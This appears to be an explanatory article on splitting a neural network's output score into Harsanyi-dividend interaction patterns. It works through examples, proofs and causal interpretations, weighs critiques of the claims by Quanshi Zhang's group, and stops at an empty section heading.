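# Splitting a neural network's output score into interaction patterns

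## What does it mean to split a network's score into patterns?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Training on examples, rather than a programmer, sets the details of that arithmetic. The arithmetic is hard to read, even when the output is as simple as a 95 per cent probability that a review is positive. Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to work out what in the input or the network produced a given output.

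One approach in that field writes the network's score for a single input as a sum of many separate effects. Each effect belongs to a set of input parts, such as three words or two image patches, and in the basic version it counts only when every part in the set is present. A group led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has developed this approach since 2021. The group holds that only a few of these effects are large in a trained network, and that those few are the patterns the network has learned.

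### One sentence and its 64 masked states

*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces the idea with the example sentence "sit down and take it easy". (DNNs are deep neural networks.) The words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down", which none of them means alone. Suppose a network classifies sentences as positive or negative, and rates this one as very probably positive.

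The inference score is the number to be explained. It must be a single number, so the researcher has to pick one output. Ren and colleagues use the log odds of the correct class, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the network's probability for that class. A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0, 0.9 gives about 2.2, and 0.99 gives about 4.6. Log odds suit a method that adds effects together because, unlike probabilities, they have no upper limit. For language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) uses the log odds of the next token.

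*How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a prompt about electromagnetic induction. The words "create", "magnetic" and "around" jointly add 1.88 to a language model's score for "conductors" as the next token. Adding to the log odds multiplies the odds, so on a log-odds scale this makes the odds of "conductors" about 6.6 times as high.

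An input variable is a piece of the input that the researcher keeps or hides as a whole. Here the variables are the six words. Other studies use phrases, image patches, table columns or parts of a 3D object. Zhang and colleagues use ten words or phrases per prompt for language models, ten patches per picture for image classifiers, and nine parts per object for a 3D shape classifier.

A masked state is the input with some variables kept and the rest hidden. Each of the six words is either kept or hidden, so the sentence has 2^6 = 64 masked states, including the full sentence and one with every word hidden. An input with ten variables has 1,024. The researcher runs the network on every masked state and records the score. The method uses only these scores to find patterns and doesn't examine the network's inner layers, although some experiments on images hide variables in an early layer rather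 than in the pixels.

A network needs a value for every input variable, so hiding a variable means replacing its value with a substitute, called the baseline value. For a column in a table, the baseline may be the column's average over the dataset. For a word, Zhang and colleagues replace its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) with a fixed embedding meant to carry no information. Different baselines lead to different effects, and Ren and colleagues call the best choice an open problem.

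### Why one number per word is not enough

Most methods for explaining a single output give each input variable one number, its attribution score. The best known is the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in the total when a player joins, taken over the possible groups of other players. For a sentence, it is how much adding a word changes the network's score, averaged over the possible sets of other words.

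If the score is 3 whenever "take", "it" and "easy" are all present, and 0 otherwise, then each of these three words has a Shapley value of 1 and every other word has a value of 0. These values correctly add up to 3 for the full sentence. But when "easy" is hidden, the values of the remaining words add up to 2, while the network's score is 0.

No other choice of numbers fixes this. To match the states in which only one of the three words remains, each word's number has to be 0, but then the total for the full sentence is 0 instead of 3. The effect comes from the three words together, so a list with one number per word can't represent it. A single pattern, {take, it, easy}, with an effect of 3, reproduces all 64 scores.

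In a real network, the word "easy" may raise the score a little by itself, and "take it" may lower it. The effect of {take, it, easy} is what remains after subtracting the effects of all the smaller sets inside it. A short formula calculates this remainder from the masked scores. It can be negative, for instance when two words repeat the same information and together raise the score by less than the sum of their separate effects.

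Ren and colleagues tested how well different explanation methods predict a network's score on masked inputs. They treated each method's numbers as effects, added up the ones that applied in a given masked state, and compared the sum with the network's actual score. For a five-layer network trained on census income data, Shapley values had a mean squared error of 55.6. The pattern effects had an error of about 0.00000000001, which is rounding error. The comparison is a little unfair, because Shapley values are meant to divide up the score of the complete input, not to predict the score when part of it is masked. Also, a method with as many adjustable effects as there are masked states can always fit their scores perfectly. The result confirms that single-variable scores lose the joint effects, but it is not evidence that the patterns are the right description of the network.

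### Three claims of different standing

This line of research rests on the claims that the split is exact, that few patterns matter, and that those few are what the network has learned. The first claim is a theorem, but the other two need evidence.

Ren and colleagues prove that if every possible set of variables may have an effect, the effects add up to the network's score on each of the 2^n masked states of an input with n variables. The papers call this exact matching "universal matching." The proof doesn't depend on any facts about the network, so any rule that assigns a number to each masked state can be split this way, including an untrained network with random settings. An exact match therefore doesn't show that the network learned anything in particular from training. It also covers only the masked states of one input under one choice of baseline values, so a new sentence needs a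 new split.

An exact split into 64 effects is no shorter than the list of 64 scores it came from. It becomes an explanation only if most of the effects are close to zero, leaving few enough for a person to read. Ren and colleagues reported that 10 to 100 patterns were enough to approximate the output of most networks they examined. Zhang and colleagues counted the salient patterns, meaning those whose effects exceed a set threshold, and found averages between 10.2 and 79.1 per input across their models, out of roughly one or two thousand candidates. These measurements depend on the threshold and on how the researchers calculated the effects. Zhang and colleagues used a procedure that favours solutions with small total effects, which may partly explain why they found so few salient patterns. The group has also proved limits on the number of salient patterns, but only for networks whose scores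 behave in certain ways as more of the input is revealed. Whether a real network meets those conditions has to be measured.

The claim about learning goes furthest. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, acknowledge that the effects could be "just a mathematical transformation" that makes the sums match the network's scores. They say they cannot prove otherwise by theory. Instead, they test, for example, whether the same patterns appear in other inputs and in other networks trained for the same task.

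The group calls a salient pattern an "interactive concept", but the word "concept" already has other meanings in research on neural networks. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition. In one common use, a concept is a direction in the network's internal activations, the numbers that its layers pass along. Researchers collect examples of something they can name, such as stripes, and look for the direction that separates those examples from others. In another use, a concept is a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers try to interpret these entries after training instead of naming them in advance. Both kinds of concept are inside the network, and researchers can look for the same direction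 or feature in any input. An interactive concept is a set of variables in one particular input, which researchers find by masking that input and watching the output. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute it to the network as a whole and not to any neuron or circuit. An internal direction for calmness might respond to both "take it easy" and "relax", whereas the interaction method would list {take, it, easy} and {relax} as separate patterns, with nothing to connect them.

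### From dividing gains to explaining networks

The mathematics is about seventy years old and comes from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can earn together and how they might share it. A game assigns a number, called a worth, to every coalition of players. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) traces the main step to Lloyd Shapley, who showed in 1953 that every such game is a weighted sum of very simple games, with unique weights. In each simple game, a coalition earns 1 if it contains every member of a certain set of players and 0 otherwise, so the set acts as a pattern that counts only when all its members are present.

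John Harsanyi treated each weight as a dividend that a coalition pays to its members, and showed that if every coalition divides its dividend equally, each player receives the Shapley value. Dehez dates the dividend to 1959, but the papers on neural networks usually cite Harsanyi's later article, *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963).

When this is applied to a network, the players are the input variables, a coalition is the set of variables kept, and its worth is the inference score. The Harsanyi dividend is then the effect of a pattern. A coalition with no members has zero worth by convention, but a network that receives only baseline values still returns some score, so the sum includes a constant for the empty set.

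*Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021), another paper from the Shanghai group, credits the preprint by Ren and colleagues with extending the dividend to neural networks and finding that most of the effects are near zero. The group's work on baseline values, *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021), came to use the same dividends. Ren, Li and colleagues (2023) changed the preprint's "causal patterns" to "inference patterns" in the abstract of the paper they published at CVPR, a computer vision conference.

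*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) extended the original AND patterns by adding OR patterns, which count when at least one of their variables is present. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) examined why there should be few patterns, and *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) examined how they develop during training.

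By 2026 much of the work had moved to large language models. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) applies the method to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on chosen examples. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) looks for patterns that different models share, and *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) examines why a model's output shifts with the wording of a prompt. Li and colleagues went back to image classifiers and tracked the patterns while removing more and more of a network's parameters.

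Most of this literature comes from one group. Quanshi Zhang is the corresponding author of the founding preprint, of the paper that questioned whether the patterns are concepts, and of the general restatement that Zhang, Ren and Lou published in 2026. The group that proposed the method has therefore also chosen most of the thresholds, baseline values and test networks. Agreement among its papers is weaker evidence than agreement between independent laboratories would be, though that is no reason to dismiss its measurements.

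*Do ResNets Route?* (2026) lists two related tools from researchers outside Shanghai. Shapiq, by Muschalik and colleagues, estimates a different family of joint effects based on Shapley values. Kang and colleagues also look for a short list of joint effects, and propose finding sparse effects of small sets of variables with the Möbius transform, which is the calculation behind Harsanyi's dividends.

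## How is each pattern's effect calculated, and why do the effects add up?

A researcher calculates what a pattern adds beyond the smaller sets inside it by starting with the smallest sets and working up, subtracting at each step what the smaller sets account for. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023), a game theory paper, defines Harsanyi dividends this way.

Write v(x_S) for the score when the variables in a set S keep their values and all others take their baseline values. Write w(S) for the effect of the pattern S. Then:

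w(S) = v(x_S) − the sum of w(T) over every smaller set T inside S

The empty set has nothing smaller inside it, so its effect is simply the score with every variable hidden.

### The calculation for "take it easy"

Suppose the whole input is the phrase "take it easy" and its three words are the input variables, which gives 2^3 = 8 masked states. The scores in this example are fictional, and a higher score means the network rates the phrase as more positive.

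| Words kept | Score | Effects of smaller sets | Effect of this set |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | none | 0 |
| take | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| easy | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| take, it | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| take, easy | 0.7 | 0.1 + 0.5 | 0.1 |
| it, easy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| take, it, easy | 2.0 | 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.1 | 1.3 |

By itself, "easy" raises the score by 0.5 and "take" raises it by 0.1. Together they score 0.7, which is 0.1 more than the sum of their separate effects, so {take, easy} has an effect of 0.1. The word "it" adds nothing alone or next to just one of the other words. But the full phrase scores 2.0, and the smaller sets account for only 0.7. The remaining 1.3 is the effect of {take, it, easy}. The four non-zero effects (0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 1.3) add up to the full score of 2.0.

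There is also a formula that goes straight from the scores to any effect, without calculating the smaller effects first. This is the usual definition of the Harsanyi dividend:

w(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(x_T), summed over all sets T contained in S, including S itself and the empty set

Here |S| is the number of variables in S. The power of −1 only sets the sign. The score for S itself gets a plus, scores with one variable fewer get a minus, scores with two fewer get a plus, and so on. For the full phrase this gives

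2.0 − (0.1 + 0.7 + 0.5) + (0.1 + 0 + 0.5) − 0 = 1.3

The signs alternate to correct for double counting. The score of the full phrase includes the 0.5 from "easy" once. Subtracting the scores of {take, easy} and {it, easy} removes that 0.5 twice, so the formula adds the score of "easy" back once. Similarly, to count the club members who speak French or German, you add the number of French speakers to the number of German speakers and subtract the number who speak both. Mathematicians call this method inclusion-exclusion. *Dressed coherent states in finite quantum systems* (2017) credits Gian-Carlo Rota with generalising it into the Möbius transform, which is another name for the formula above.

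The papers on neural networks differ in how they treat the constant, which is the score with everything hidden. Ren and colleagues count it as the effect of the empty set. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, first subtract it from every score, so the empty set has an effect of zero. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* writes it as a separate term in front of the sum. The sum must then leave out the empty set, or the constant would be counted twice. Every other set has the same effect under all three conventions.

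### Why the effects match every masked state

By the exact matching theorem, the score v(x_S) for any set S of input variables equals the sum of w(T) over all sets T contained in S. In other words, the score of a masked state is the sum of the effects of the patterns whose variables are all unmasked.

When "it" is hidden, the patterns that still count are {take}, {easy} and {take, easy}. Their effects of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 add up to 0.7, which matches the table. The pattern {take, it, easy} includes the hidden word, so its effect of 1.3 doesn't count.

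The step-by-step definition sets w(S) equal to the score minus the smaller effects, so the theorem follows just by moving those effects to the other side of the equation. The formula with alternating signs does need a proof, because the other effects don't appear in it.

The proof starts by replacing each effect in the sum with its formula, which gives a long list of scores with plus and minus signs. Many scores appear several times, so the next step is to count the appearances of one score, v(x_L). It appears once in the formula for each set T that contains L and lies within S. Its sign is plus if the number of variables in T but not in L is even, and minus if that number is odd.

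Now suppose that L is smaller than S, so some variable j is in S but not in L. We can pair each set T that doesn't contain j with the set formed by adding j to it. The two sets in a pair differ by one variable, so v(x_L) has a plus sign in one set's term and a minus sign in the other's, and the two cancel. Every set T belongs to exactly one pair, so all appearances of v(x_L) cancel.

The only score without such a variable j is v(x_S). It appears once, in the formula for w(S), with a plus sign. So the sum equals v(x_S), which completes the proof.

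In the example, the formulas for {easy} and {take, it, easy} add the score of "easy", and those for {take, easy} and {it, easy} subtract it, so it cancels when all the effects are added up. The same happens to every other score except the 2.0.

Ren and colleagues do the same count with binomial coefficients. If S has d more variables than L, there are "d choose m" ways to form a set T by adding m of those d variables to L. The total is the sum of (−1)^m times "d choose m" over all m from 0 to d, which equals (1 − 1)^d. This is one when d is zero and zero otherwise.

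### Why no other effects would match

These are also the only effects that add up to the score in every state. Ren and colleagues prove this by induction on the size of the pattern, following the order of the table above. The effect of the empty set must equal the score with everything hidden, because no other pattern counts in that state. With only "take" visible, only the empty set and {take} count, so the effect of {take} must be the difference between two known scores. With "take" and "easy" visible, the only effect still unknown is that of {take, easy}. Each new state adds one equation and one unknown, so each effect has only one possible value.

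*Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026) notes that the simple games in Shapley's 1953 result form a basis for all games, so their weights, called dividends, are unique.

Ren and colleagues call the Harsanyi dividend "the unique metric that satisfies the faithfulness requirement", where faithfulness means exact matching. This is correct only once the researcher has fixed the input variables and baseline values, and has required all of a pattern's variables to be present for it to count. A different baseline changes the scores and therefore the effects. A different rule for when a pattern counts, such as the OR rule, gives a different list that can match the same scores just as well.

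Uniqueness also depends on the match being exact. Once a researcher drops the small effects to get a readable list, the match is approximate and many other lists may fit about as well. Ren and colleagues keep the remaining dividends at their calculated values, because they argue that freely fitted numbers would lack the dividends' meaning in game theory. Zhang and colleagues do fit the numbers, and allow an error on every masked state of up to 2 per cent of the average gap between the score of a full input and its score with everything hidden. The uniqueness proof doesn't apply to effects fitted this way.

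Where uniqueness does apply, any set of effects that matches every masked state must be the Harsanyi dividends, however it was found. Ren, Gao and colleagues use this to connect the effects to the network score's Taylor series, which expresses a smooth function as a sum of products of powers. They expand the score around the baseline values. Each term then involves certain variables and is zero if any of them is at its baseline, just as an AND pattern contributes nothing when one of its variables is missing. If they group the terms by the variables they contain, the group totals match every masked state, so by uniqueness each total is the effect of that set of variables.

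For example, suppose the score is 2x + xy², both baselines are 0, and the input is x = 1 and y = 3. The effect of {x} is 2, the effect of {x, y} is 9, and {y} has no effect. The formula gives the same answer for the pair: 11 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 9. Many networks contain ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and leave positive inputs unchanged. These units have a kink at zero and, strictly speaking, no higher derivatives, so Ren, Gao and colleagues propose using finite differences instead of derivatives.

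### Seven properties of the effects

Ren and colleagues prove that the effects have seven properties, which they call axioms. In game theory, axioms are conditions that a good measure should meet.

Efficiency means that all the effects add up to the score of the full input. This is the special case of the exact matching theorem where nothing is hidden.

Linearity means that when two scores are added, each pattern's effects on them add too. To study why a language model prefers one next word to another, a researcher could use the difference between the two words' log odds as the score. Each pattern's effect on that score is its effect on the first word's log odds minus its effect on the second's. This wouldn't work for a non-linear combination, such as the product of the two log odds.

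Under the dummy property, a dummy variable, which always adds the same amount whatever else is present, has no joint effects with other variables. In the example, "it" is not a dummy, because it adds nothing alone, next to "take", or next to "easy", but adds 1.3 when both are present. Ren and colleagues state this property slightly too broadly. As they write it, even the dummy variable's own effect would have to be zero, although the variable may well raise the score by itself. Ren, Gao and colleagues correct this by limiting the property to patterns that contain at least one other variable.

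Symmetry means that if swapping one variable for another never changes the score, the two variables have equal effects with the same partners. Anonymity means that if a researcher renumbers the variables, each effect moves to the renumbered set and keeps its value. Word order can still matter to the network, because moving a word to another place in the sentence creates a different input with its own scores.

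A large pattern's effect is perhaps easiest to understand recursively. Adding a variable to a pattern gives a new pattern whose effect equals the original pattern's effect when that variable is always present, minus the original pattern's effect when it is hidden. For example, the joint effect of "take" and "easy" is 0.1 when "it" is hidden and 2.0 − 0.1 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.4 when "it" is always present. The difference, 1.3, is the effect of all three words. So a three-word effect measures how much the third word changes the interaction between the other two, and a four-word effect measures how much a fourth word changes the three-word interaction.

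Recursion also makes the arithmetic quick. The calculation starts with the list of scores and goes through the variables one at a time. For each variable, it takes the entry for every set containing that variable and subtracts the current entry for the same set without it. After the last variable, the list holds the effects. This takes 12 subtractions for three words and 5,120 for ten variables. Running the network on every masked state is the slow part. With 25 image patches there would be more than 33 million states, which Zhang and colleagues consider intractable.

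The last property, interaction distribution, applies when a score equals some number c if all the variables in a set T are present, and 0 otherwise. The effect of T is then c, and every other effect is zero. Together with linearity, this means that if someone builds a score by adding up AND patterns, the formula returns exactly those patterns.

Ren and colleagues tested this on functions such as x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆, where every variable is 0 or 1. A product of such variables is 1 only when all of them are 1, so each of the three terms is an AND pattern. The researchers measured the overlap between the true patterns and the ones each method ranked highest, dividing the number of patterns on both lists by the number on either. On functions of this kind, the average overlap was 1.00 for the Harsanyi dividend and 0.61 for the Shapley interaction index, another measure of joint effects from game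 theory. But the theorem already guarantees a perfect result for a sum of AND patterns, so the 1.00 is a check of the code more than of the method. The researchers also trained two networks to imitate known combinations of AND and OR rules, and there the overlaps were 0.97 and 0.98. Those results were not guaranteed, since a trained network might have fitted the rules in some other way.

Exact matching already determines every effect, so the seven properties follow from the formula and add no separate support. They show that the effects are a sensible way to divide up a score, but they would hold just as well if the scores had nothing to do with language or images. Ren and colleagues' claim that the properties demonstrate the "trustworthiness" of the effects is therefore too strong.

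### The theorem holds for any table of numbers

To see that exact matching doesn't need a network at all, replace the eight scores in the "take it easy" table with the first eight digits of pi, in the same order: 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6. The formula gives these effects:

| Set | "Score" | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 3 |
| take | 1 | −2 |
| it | 4 | 1 |
| easy | 1 | −2 |
| take, it | 5 | 3 |
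| take, easy | 9 | 10 |
| it, easy | 2 | 0 |
| take, it, easy | 6 | −7 |

The effects add up to 6, as they should for the full phrase. With "it" hidden, the effects that count are 3, −2, −2 and 10, which add up to 9, also the correct score. These scores are digits of pi, and no network read the phrase, so the table is not evidence that "take" and "easy" strongly reinforce each other or that "it" spoils the combination, though it could easily be read that way.

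The same theorem also appears in fields unrelated to explaining networks. *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) proves it for groups of cooperating agents, and *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) uses it to study the value of stored memories. *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (2026) instead starts from effects that add up and derives the formula from them, noting that this takes "no additional assumptions".

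Ren and colleagues write that the theorem lets people use the effects to "predict DNN outputs on randomly masked samples". "Predict" is misleading, because calculating the effects requires those outputs. Suppose a researcher had measured seven of the eight states of "take it easy" but not the full phrase. The known effects would add up to 0.7, but the true score is 2.0. The researcher could find the missing 1.3 only by running the network on the full phrase. To predict an unmeasured score, the researcher has to assume something about the missing effects, for example that they are zero, and the theorem gives no reason to think so.

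The effects depend only on the scores, so two networks with the same scores have identical effects even if they work in completely different ways inside. One might have an internal feature that responds to the phrase "take it easy", while the other stores all eight scores in a lookup table. There is therefore a similar gap in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, which concludes after stating the theorem that the effects can count as "the detailed inference patterns that constitute the LLM's internal logic". Zhang and colleagues more carefully describe their method as projecting whatever patterns a network has onto AND and OR patterns, and accept that the result is "not fully equivalent to the true function".

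Even the individual effects depend on a convention for assigning credit. In the full phrase, "easy" still gets 0.5, because that is what it adds when every other word is hidden. The formula credits the larger patterns with any change the other words cause. It can't express the interpretation a person might give, that "easy" has a different meaning inside the idiom and contributes nothing on its own there.

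A trained network and a random table can differ in how large their effects are. Suppose the scores for ten variables were independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. The effect of a single variable is the difference between two scores, so its standard deviation would be about 1.4. The effect of all ten variables combines 1,024 scores, so its standard deviation would be 32. The split would still be exact, but nearly all of the 1,024 effects would be large, so the list would be useless as an explanation.

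At the other extreme, *Dressed coherent states in finite quantum systems* points out that if every group's total is the sum of what its members contribute alone, all the joint effects are zero. *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* describes the cases in between, where effects vanish above a certain size. For example, if ten variables have no effects beyond pairs, 55 effects and a constant are enough to reproduce all 1,024 scores. A short list of effects therefore depends on the particular scores, whereas an exact match is possible for any scores. But a short list doesn't show that the network learned those patterns in training, since a weighted sum of the inputs with random weights also gives one.

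## In what sense are the patterns causal?

Ren and colleagues draw the sum of effects as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to the things they affect. The graph has three layers. The bottom layer has one switch per input variable, which is 1 when the variable is visible and 0 when the researcher masks it. The middle layer has one node per pattern, which is 1 when all of the pattern's variables are visible and 0 otherwise. The top layer is the output, which adds up the effects of the patterns whose nodes are 1.

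They write the graph as a structural causal model, a framework developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In such a model, each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. If X_i is the switch for variable i, C_S the node for pattern S, and Y the output, the equations are:

C_S = the product of X_i over all variables i in S

Y = the sum of w(S) · C_S over all patterns S

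For the fictional scores of "take it easy" in the previous section, the second equation becomes:

Y = 0.1·X_take + 0.5·X_easy + 0.1·X_take·X_easy + 1.3·X_take·X_it·X_easy

Nothing in the model is random. Ren and colleagues also write it with probabilities, but each of these is either 0 or 1.

### Masking as an intervention

An intervention in a structural causal model sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations as they are. In this graph, masking a word sets its switch to 0. Masking "easy" turns off {easy}, {take, easy} and {take, it, easy}, whose effects add up to 1.9, so the score falls from 2.0 to 0.1. In general, masking a variable lowers the score by the total effect of the active patterns that contain it.

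A researcher can mask one word, leave the rest of the input unchanged, and run the same network with and without that word. The claim that masking "easy" causes the score to fall by 1.9 is therefore as secure as a causal claim can be, and it doesn't need a causal graph. Causal claims are usually harder to establish because the researcher can't control everything. For example, people who take a medicine may differ in other ways from people who don't.

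The causal status of the pattern nodes is less clear. Masking cannot turn off {take, it, easy} while leaving all three words visible, so nobody can switch off that node alone and observe the score fall by 1.3. The 1.3 is calculated from the scores of eight masked states, assuming that patterns act as ANDs and that their effects add. Graphs built on other assumptions can fit the same eight scores with different nodes and different "causal effects".

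### Causes in the network and causes in the world

Ren and colleagues limit their claim to "mathematical causality" between a network's input and output, as opposed to the "natural true causality potentially hidden in data". Suppose a network trained on census data gives people in managerial jobs a higher score for a large income. Masking the job column would show how much the network relies on it, but not whether promoting someone raises their income, because the network may have picked up a correlation with age or education.

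*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) calls values "interventional" if they explain the prediction algorithm and ignore how the features affect each other in the world, and "causal" if they try to include those relationships. For example, education affects which jobs a person can get. An interventional explanation changes the education column but not the job column, while a causal one also accounts for the change in likely jobs. By these definitions, the patterns are interventional.

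The authors themselves may have doubted the word "causal", since they removed it from the abstract on the conference's website, although the accepted paper keeps the causal terms throughout. By 2026, Zhang and colleagues were describing a similar structure, with OR patterns added, as a "logical model".

### What happens when a word changes

The graph matches the network's score for every masking of one input, by the exact matching theorem. But each switch has only two positions, the original word and its baseline value, so the graph cannot represent a different word.

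The decomposition still gives some information about what happens when a word is replaced. If "take it easy" becomes "take it seriously" and the baseline values stay the same, the effects of {take}, {it} and {take, it} don't change, because the formula calculates them with the third word hidden. The four patterns that contain the third word need new effects, which the researcher can find only by running the network again. Replacing one variable always leaves half of the effects unchanged and makes the other half unknown, including everything the new word does.

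An example from Ren and colleagues illustrates the half that stays in place. They compared "it's just not very smart" with "he is just not very smart" in a network trained to judge sentiment. The pattern {not, smart} had an effect of −13.481 in both sentences, and {not, very} had −12.826 in both. They take this as a sign that shared patterns can serve as basic elements of what the network has learned. But once every word except "not", "very" and "smart" is hidden, the two sentences are the same input, so the effects had to agree. (Their footnote gives the score as a probability, but a two-word effect on a probability can't be below −2. The numbers must be on some other scale.)

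Changing the word order greatly changed the effects of some patterns. When "it's just not very smart" became "it's not just very smart", the effect of {just, not, very, smart} went from −0.715 to 3.563, and that of {it, just, not, very} from −1.510 to 5.908. Ren and colleagues present this as evidence that their method is sensitive to position, unlike a model that only counts words. That is fair, but it also means that the graph for one sentence would have given the wrong effects for the other.

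### The nodes are not steps in the calculation

A network also has its own structural causal model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) defines one for a small network. The model's variables are the input, the activations of two hidden layers and the output, and its equations are each layer's arithmetic. An intervention might set one neuron to zero or copy an activation from one run into another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies networks' internal workings, test causal claims with such interventions. A survey of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), describes causal testing as changing activations, hidden states or attention patterns and measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

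The pattern graph has none of the network's inner variables, and its middle layer need not correspond to any of them. Suppose a tiny network adds three inputs and squares the total, each input is 1, and the baselines are 0. The score is 1 with one input visible, 4 with two and 9 with three. The split gives each single input an effect of 1, each pair an effect of 2, and the triple an effect of 0. The graph therefore has six active pattern nodes, while the network calculates only one intermediate number, the total. Halving that total inside the network would reduce the score from 9 to 2.25, but the graph can't represent this intervention because it has no node for the total.

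Ren and colleagues found some evidence of the same separation when they trained networks of different depths on artificial functions and census data. Networks with more layers and parameters did not necessarily have larger graphs. This makes sense if the graph describes the relationship between input and output, however the network computes it.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends that researchers specify which variables a causal claim is about, which interventions define it, and which other explanations still fit the evidence. Ren and colleagues are clear about their variables and interventions, but they are less careful about other explanations when they write that matching every masked output "guarantees that the causal graph encodes the same logic" as the network. The theorem guarantees only that the graph and the network produce the same scores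 under masking, and networks with different logic can produce the same scores.

### Objections to forcing a feature to its baseline

The main dispute about causal readings of attribution methods is over what it means to remove a feature. In the interventional approach, which includes masking with baseline values, the researcher sets the feature to another value and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. In the conditional approach, the researcher averages the network's output over inputs that are typical given the features still visible.

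*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both approaches. The conditional approach needs an extra model of how the features depend on each other. The interventional approach produces inputs unlike anything in the data, which researchers call "out-of-distribution" inputs. For example, if a table has columns for age and years of work, replacing a 20-year-old's age with the average may be harmless, but replacing their years of work with an average of, say, 22 gives the network a 20-year-old with 22 years of work, which is impossible.

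*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) had already defended the interventional approach. It argues that proposals to use conditional distributions rest on a misconception about causality, because the question is how the algorithm's output depends on its inputs. If a network does not use the age column but does use a closely related one, a conditional method may still give age some credit, because knowing someone's age helps to predict the output. An interventional method gives it none. The patterns share this advantage, since a variable that the network does not use never belongs to a pattern with a non-zero effect.

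The defence is convincing when the question is what a network does with its inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise treats the interventional question as the natural one for debugging and discovering mechanisms, but adds that this question assumes the features can be changed independently. A computer can always hide one word and keep the others, but the network's response to the resulting fragment may not explain its response to the full sentence.

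*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this worry by counting an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated family of interventions and the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. The patterns meet the first requirement perfectly when all their effects are kept. Whether the second is met depends on the network. Ren and colleagues describe ordinary training and adversarial training, which uses inputs with small changes chosen to mislead the network, but not training on masked inputs. They correctly point out that the patterns match the network's scores exactly whether or not the input variables depend on each other. Critics don't dispute this, but they are concerned that the matched scores may come from inputs on which the network behaves unusually.

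Intervening inside the network has the same difficulty. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions on hidden activations often push them away from the values they take in normal use.

### Merging shared words into an And-Or graph

Even a short list of patterns can be tedious to read if the same words keep appearing together. Ren and colleagues therefore rewrite the causal graph as an And-Or graph, which can have extra layers for groups of variables that several patterns share. An AND node is on when everything below it is on. The top node is called an "OR" node, but it adds up effects and is unrelated to OR patterns.

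Four of the patterns in their example sentence, "sit down and take it easy", are enough to show the method. The new node α stands for "sit" and "down" together, and β for "it" and "easy".

| Pattern | After merging |
|---|---|
| sit, down | α |
| sit, and | sit, and |
| take, it, easy | take, β |
| sit, down, it, easy | α, β |

To decide which groups to merge, they use the minimum description length principle, which favours whatever description takes the least space to write down. Each word or group gets a share p of the total, in proportion to the absolute effects of the patterns that use it. Mentioning it costs −log p, so things that appear often, or in strong patterns, are cheap to mention. The total length has two parts:

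total length = κ × (the average cost of a word or group) + (the average cost of writing out a pattern)

The first average uses the shares p as weights, and the second gives more weight to patterns with larger effects. The factor κ is 10 divided by the sum of all the absolute effects. The procedure repeatedly adds the group that shortens the description most per word in the group.

Suppose each of the four patterns has an effect of 1. With base-2 logarithms, the description is initially 13.0 long. Adding β shortens it to 10.4, and then adding α shortens it to 9.5. The next most efficient step would be to merge "sit" and "and", but the procedure stops here because only one pattern contains both, and it requires the best remaining group to be shared by more than one pattern.

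The formula doesn't count the words listed inside a new group. If the connections between the words and the new nodes are included, the graph in this small example has 11 connections both before and after merging. Merging reduces the number of connections only when many patterns share a group. For a network that recognised a handwritten 4, Ren and colleagues divided the digit by hand into eight parts. Their graph had five shared groups, four with two parts and one with three.

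Merging changes no effect or score, and it adds no evidence about the network. The node β is a convenient abbreviation, introduced because "it" and "easy" appear together in strong patterns. Only an experiment on the hidden layers could establish whether the network has an internal feature for those two words.

### Tests against known patterns

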